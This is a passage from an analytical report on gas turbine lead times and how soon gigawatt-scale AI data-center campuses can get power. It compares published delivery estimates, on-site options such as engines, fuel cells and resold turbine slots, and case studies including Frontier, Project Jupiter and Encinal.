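Utilities have a clearer interest in quoting a long lead time when they want a regulator to approve a plant early. In July 2025, opponents wanted LG&E and KU to wait until data center companies had made financial commitments. Bellar (2025) replied in *Rebuttal Testimony of Lonnie E. Bellar* that a data center could be ready in as little as 18 months, but the utilities' two planned plants could not operate until 2030 and 2031. The guide that Bellar cited for the 18 months gives three to five years for new power plants. The utilities'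 later filings are more reliable because they give the dates of signed reservations and contracts, although the operating dates in them are still plans.

Research organizations have weaker incentives, though most of these favor reporting long waits. Noble's article urges utilities to plan early. Wood Mackenzie's release promotes a report with "manufacturing scarcity" in its title. GridLab recommends that planners look harder at solar, wind and batteries, which look better if gas plants are slow to build and expensive. SemiAnalysis sells an energy model and has warned investors that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak, a warning that shorter waits would support. But it also promotes on-site power as a way around a slow grid, which gives it a reason to emphasize delays at utility plants.

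### The range on a common definition

The estimates differ much less when they all measure the same wait, from reserving a slot to delivery of a new heavy-duty turbine. The table applies the likely corrections and adds the delivery years that a Siemens Energy sales executive gave in Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026).

| Source, 2026 | Published figure | Correction | Wait from reservation to delivery |
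| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noble, March and April | About 5 years | None, if the order means the reservation | About 5 years |
| Wood Mackenzie, April | 6 years | Subtract 18 months of site work | About 4.5 years |
| Siemens Energy, in Argus, April | 2030 to 2031 | Count from April 2026 | 3.7 to 5.7 years |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June | 3 to 4 years | Add 6 to 12 months between reservation and firm order | 3.5 to 5 years |

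The corrections for Wood Mackenzie and SemiAnalysis are guesses about what each firm counted. A wait of three and a half years also looks too short for most new buyers. It would require delivery around the end of 2029, and GE Vernova had only about 10 GW left for that year in December 2025. Buyers who reserved in the late summer of 2025 got shorter waits than those who reserved a year later. West Alton's waits are 2.8 to 4.3 years, and Mill Creek 6's turbine would arrive after about 4.3 years if it came 18 months before the plant's start date. For a reservation signed in mid-2026, the plausible range is about four to five and a half years, with delivery between mid-2030 and the end of 2031.

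## When can a gigawatt AI campus that orders turbines now be powered?

A campus that depends on new heavy-duty turbines gets its first power at

order date + wait for delivery + installation time

or later, if permits, the gas supply or transformers take longer. Published waits for large turbines run from about three to six years. If a developer reserves turbines in December 2026, waits of 3, 4.5 and 6 years put delivery in late 2029, mid-2031 and late 2032.

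Installation adds one to two years for heavy-duty turbines, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's mid-2026 survey of 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power. GE Vernova's figure is 18 months. SemiAnalysis's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gives about two years for a large combined-cycle plant. The table uses one year for simple cycle and two for combined cycle.

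| Wait | Delivery | First power, simple cycle | First power, combined cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 4.5 years | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2033 |
| 6 years | Late 2032 | Late 2033 | Late 2034 |

The middle row is the most realistic. Few new buyers of a large turbine can get one in three years, and the six-year estimate probably already includes site work, so the last row may count that work twice. A GE Vernova customer who reserves now can expect to wait closer to five years, which makes the date in the middle row about six months later.

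A campus with a combined-cycle plant could get some power close to the simple-cycle date, because turbines usually arrive one after another and the developer can run them in simple cycle while the steam equipment is being installed. Fermi America, a Texas developer, plans to do this with three used turbines that produce 135 MW without steam and more than 200 MW with it.

### What can be done before delivery

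While they wait for the turbines, developers can do much of the other work, such as getting permits, pouring foundations, laying the gas pipeline and putting up the data center buildings. They can also order the transformers that raise the generators' voltage. In June 2026, these had lead times of three to four years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so a set ordered in December would arrive between late 2029 and late 2030. That is early enough for a turbine that arrives in mid-2031, but it could delay a campus that gets one in three years.

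Pipelines and air permits are usually quicker. A 13-mile pipeline for the Louisiana plants that will supply Meta should take 19 months from federal filing to service, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). A simple-cycle plant needs a full federal air review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. At Holbrook and colleagues' illustrative emission rate, a plant reaches that limit at about 259 MW, so a 1 GW plant would emit almost four times the limit. Regulators have a year by law to decide on a complete application, but preparing one also takes time.

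A developer who starts early can have permits and pipelines in place within a four-and-a-half-year wait for turbines. When the equipment arrives in one or two years, permits and pipelines often take longer than that, so they delay the faster options more.

### Faster options

Many developers plan to supply their data centers directly from on-site generators, an arrangement called behind-the-meter power. Some of this is bridging power, which runs the campus until a grid connection or larger turbines are ready. If GE Vernova ships an aeroderivative turbine as a bridge two years before a heavy-duty one, the campus gets power three years sooner, because the aeroderivative turbine also takes less time to commission.

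The table compares the main options. Pandey and colleagues reported the waits for small turbines, engines and used machines in December 2025, when waits were still rising. Most of the other waits come from single purchases in 2026, and the next buyer may not get the same wait. The first-power dates assume that permits and gas are ready in time.

| Option | Wait for equipment | Unit size | First power if ordered in December 2026 | Main drawback |
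| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbines that a partner reserved earlier | Depends on the original reservation | Up to 600 MW | About 2028, if similar to Microsoft's deal with Chevron | The buyer must find a partner that has them |
| Resold heavy-duty slot | About 2 years or less | About 400 MW | By 2030 | High premium |
| Doosan heavy-duty turbine | Just over 3 years | 380 MW | Early 2031 | Little operating record in the United States |
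| Ansaldo AE64.3A | 6 to 18 months | 78 MW | 2028 to 2029 | A gigawatt takes 13, before spares |
| Aeroderivative and small industrial turbines | 12 to 36 months | 5 to 60 MW | 2028 to mid-2030 | Use more fuel than a large combined-cycle plant |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | 0.5 to 20 MW | 2028 to late 2029 | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Under 8 months in one deal | About 0.3 MW | 2027 for a first phase | About twice the cost of engines |
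| Used industrial turbines | Under 12 months | About 45 MW | By early 2028 | Limited supply |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in Virginia | Not applicable | As late as 2033 | Utilities often postpone the date |

Early reservations explain some of the most ambitious dates. Homer City in Pennsylvania expected its first turbines in June 2026, 14 months after its announcement and much too soon for a new order. A buyer without a reservation can buy someone else's. Holbrook and colleagues describe one slot that sold for 16 percent above the factory's fixed price, or 46 percent above it with all costs included. Some sellers are speculators who paid deposits but have no data center site.

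Doosan has become a serious competitor. American buyers ordered 29 large turbines in the first half of 2026, seven of them from Doosan and one from Siemens Energy, according to Herald Economy's *‘가스터빈 다크호스’ 두산에너빌, 美 시장서 전통 강호 獨에 압승* (2026). Under a March 2026 data center contract, Doosan will deliver seven turbines, one a month from May 2029, according to 홍 (2026), *텍사스 AI 전력시장 열린다⋯두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 기회*. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had ordered five Doosan turbines by December 2025. Doosan shipped the first in October 2026, according to Edaily's *두산에너빌리티, 美 첫 가스터빈 출하…스페이스XAI에 공급* (2026).

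That early advantage may not last. By mid-2026 Doosan had taken 24 orders in all, or two years of output at the 12 a year cited in *가스터빈 주문 밀려드는데…두산, 연 12기로 충분할까* (김, 2026).

Small machines make breakdowns easier to cover, because the campus loses perhaps 20 MW when one stops, compared with 400 MW for a large turbine. But they need more maintenance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant would need 500 engines of 5 MW each and almost 40 minor services a week.

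Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they pollute less and can be easier to permit. Nebius, a cloud company, signed for 328 MW from the manufacturer Bloom Energy in May 2026 and expected to start operating the same year. A gigawatt order would take half of the 2 GW that Bloom hopes to be able to make each year by the end of 2026.

Renting can be faster than any purchase. xAI brought mobile gas generators to Memphis in June 2024 and powered its first chips there by early September. For its second site, it put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where they could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

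A campus can still connect to the grid, but connection dates are unreliable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027, then move the date to 2029. In June 2026, Texas approved rules that let a campus combine grid power with its own generation. A 1,000 MW campus could, for example, draw no more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself.

### Four large campuses

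The 2.3 GW plant that OpenAI and Oracle ordered in October 2025 is the best example of how quickly a campus can open without large turbines. It uses more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each to power Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. By September 2026, 11 months after the order, the campus was about to start operating, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That is shorter than the usual wait for engines, probably because the supplier, VoltaGrid, had reserved some before the deal. Thomas expected most of the power to come later, in 2027.

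Frontier also shows that a "gigawatt campus" can need much more than a gigawatt of generators. Its computing equipment uses 1.4 GW, and its power plant has 64 percent more capacity than that. Most of the extra capacity is for cooling on hot days, and the rest replaces engines that are out of service.

Project Jupiter in New Mexico, another OpenAI and Oracle campus, had much more trouble. In November 2025 its developer applied to build two plants with dozens of small turbines, keeping each plant's emissions just under the 250-ton limit. The state objected that such a narrow margin was unenforceable, and the developer lowered its proposed emissions cap. The public sent in 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells.

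That still left the date of first power uncertain. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air permit proceedings, and the pipeline still had no approved route when its contractual start date passed. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full plant in mid-2028. Fuel cells can be installed in weeks, but they are of little help until the gas arrives.

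The other two projects are at an earlier stage. If the developers of the 9.2 GW proposal for Portsmouth, Ohio, reserved all 24 to 30 turbines in December 2026 and waited 4.5 years, they would have first power in mid-2032 at the earliest. The order would equal almost a third of GE Vernova's planned output for 2030, so the last turbines would probably arrive much later than the first.

The American and Korean governments are backing a 6.5 GW combined-cycle plant at Encinal, Texas, for a neighboring 5 GW AI campus. The first phase is planned to start commercial operation in 2029, and the whole plant is due to be finished in 2032. But in October 2026 the project had no confirmed turbine supplier, according to 홍. Even in simple cycle, a turbine would have to arrive by the end of 2028 to start in 2029. The 2029 date looks unrealistic with new heavy-duty turbines, unless one of the developers already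 holds early slots.

### How much on-site power will be built?

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had asked in their headline whether such power would pass 40 GW by 2028, and they expected it to supply well over half of new American data centers from that year on.

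Cleanview, the research company that Thomas runs, is more doubtful. Of the roughly 90 GW that developers planned in mid-2026, only 2.2 percent was operating and another 1.2 percent was under construction. About 60 percent had no permit and existed only as announcements or early plans. Fermi America says its Texas campus is under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Fermi had no tenant and could not raise the money to build without one.

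Permits are not reliable evidence either. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas applied for a permit to run 5,230 MW of generators, but Holbrook and colleagues found a gas contract that would fuel only about 750 MW.

The two companies count different things, but both expect about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. Cleanview expects 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects are late. To reach 40 GW by the end of 2028, developers would have to add 27 to 35 GW that year, more than twice what they would add in 2027 even if everything went well. That would also require more than half of the equipment in SemiAnalysis's count to be running within about two years.

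This makes 40 GW by the end of 2028 look too high, though the firm orders suggest that much of that capacity could arrive by 2030. Cleanview's doubts also apply more to the announcements than to the orders. In February, its *Bypassing the Grid* found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the 46 projects the company was then tracking.

### Do turbines limit AI growth?

GE Vernova said in July 2026 that data centers directly account for only about 20 percent of its gigawatts under contract. That is about 23 GW. The figure at Siemens Energy is about 25 percent.

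These shares understate the effect of AI on the turbine market because they leave out turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers. GE Vernova separates data centers from "traditional customers", which presumably include utilities. The turbines for Entergy's seven plants for Meta would count as utility purchases at any manufacturer that sorts its orders this way. This indirect demand would be hard to measure, since a utility's new plant often serves homes and factories as well.

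There is a strong case that developers can work around the turbine shortage for individual campuses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the shortage had proved far easier to overcome than many people feared. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines for Frontier, plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

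Developers can also afford less efficient machines. A power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and Thomas puts the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing at $10–12 billion a year. Opening a year earlier could therefore bring in twice the cost of the plant, though much of that revenue would go to chips and other expenses.

Thomas also found only one campus in the survey that planned to use heavy-duty turbines on site. That count probably understates their role. Microsoft's Texas project and xAI's Doosan order both involve them, and Google plans to combine more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines with fuel cells in Wyoming.

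The shortage matters more for the industry as a whole, because most data centers still use the grid. SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States would add 21 GW of data centers in 2026, seven times the on-site capacity due to be running by December. It expected less than 10 GW of new gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, and no spare capacity on the grid by 2027. Utilities need large turbines to catch up and cannot easily use thousands of small engines instead.

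Turbines are only one cause of delay for power plants that supply the grid. In PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States, permitting caused 29 percent of changes to power project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026. Supply-chain delays, including those for turbines, caused 23 percent. More turbines would help utilities serve new data centers, but many plants would still be late.
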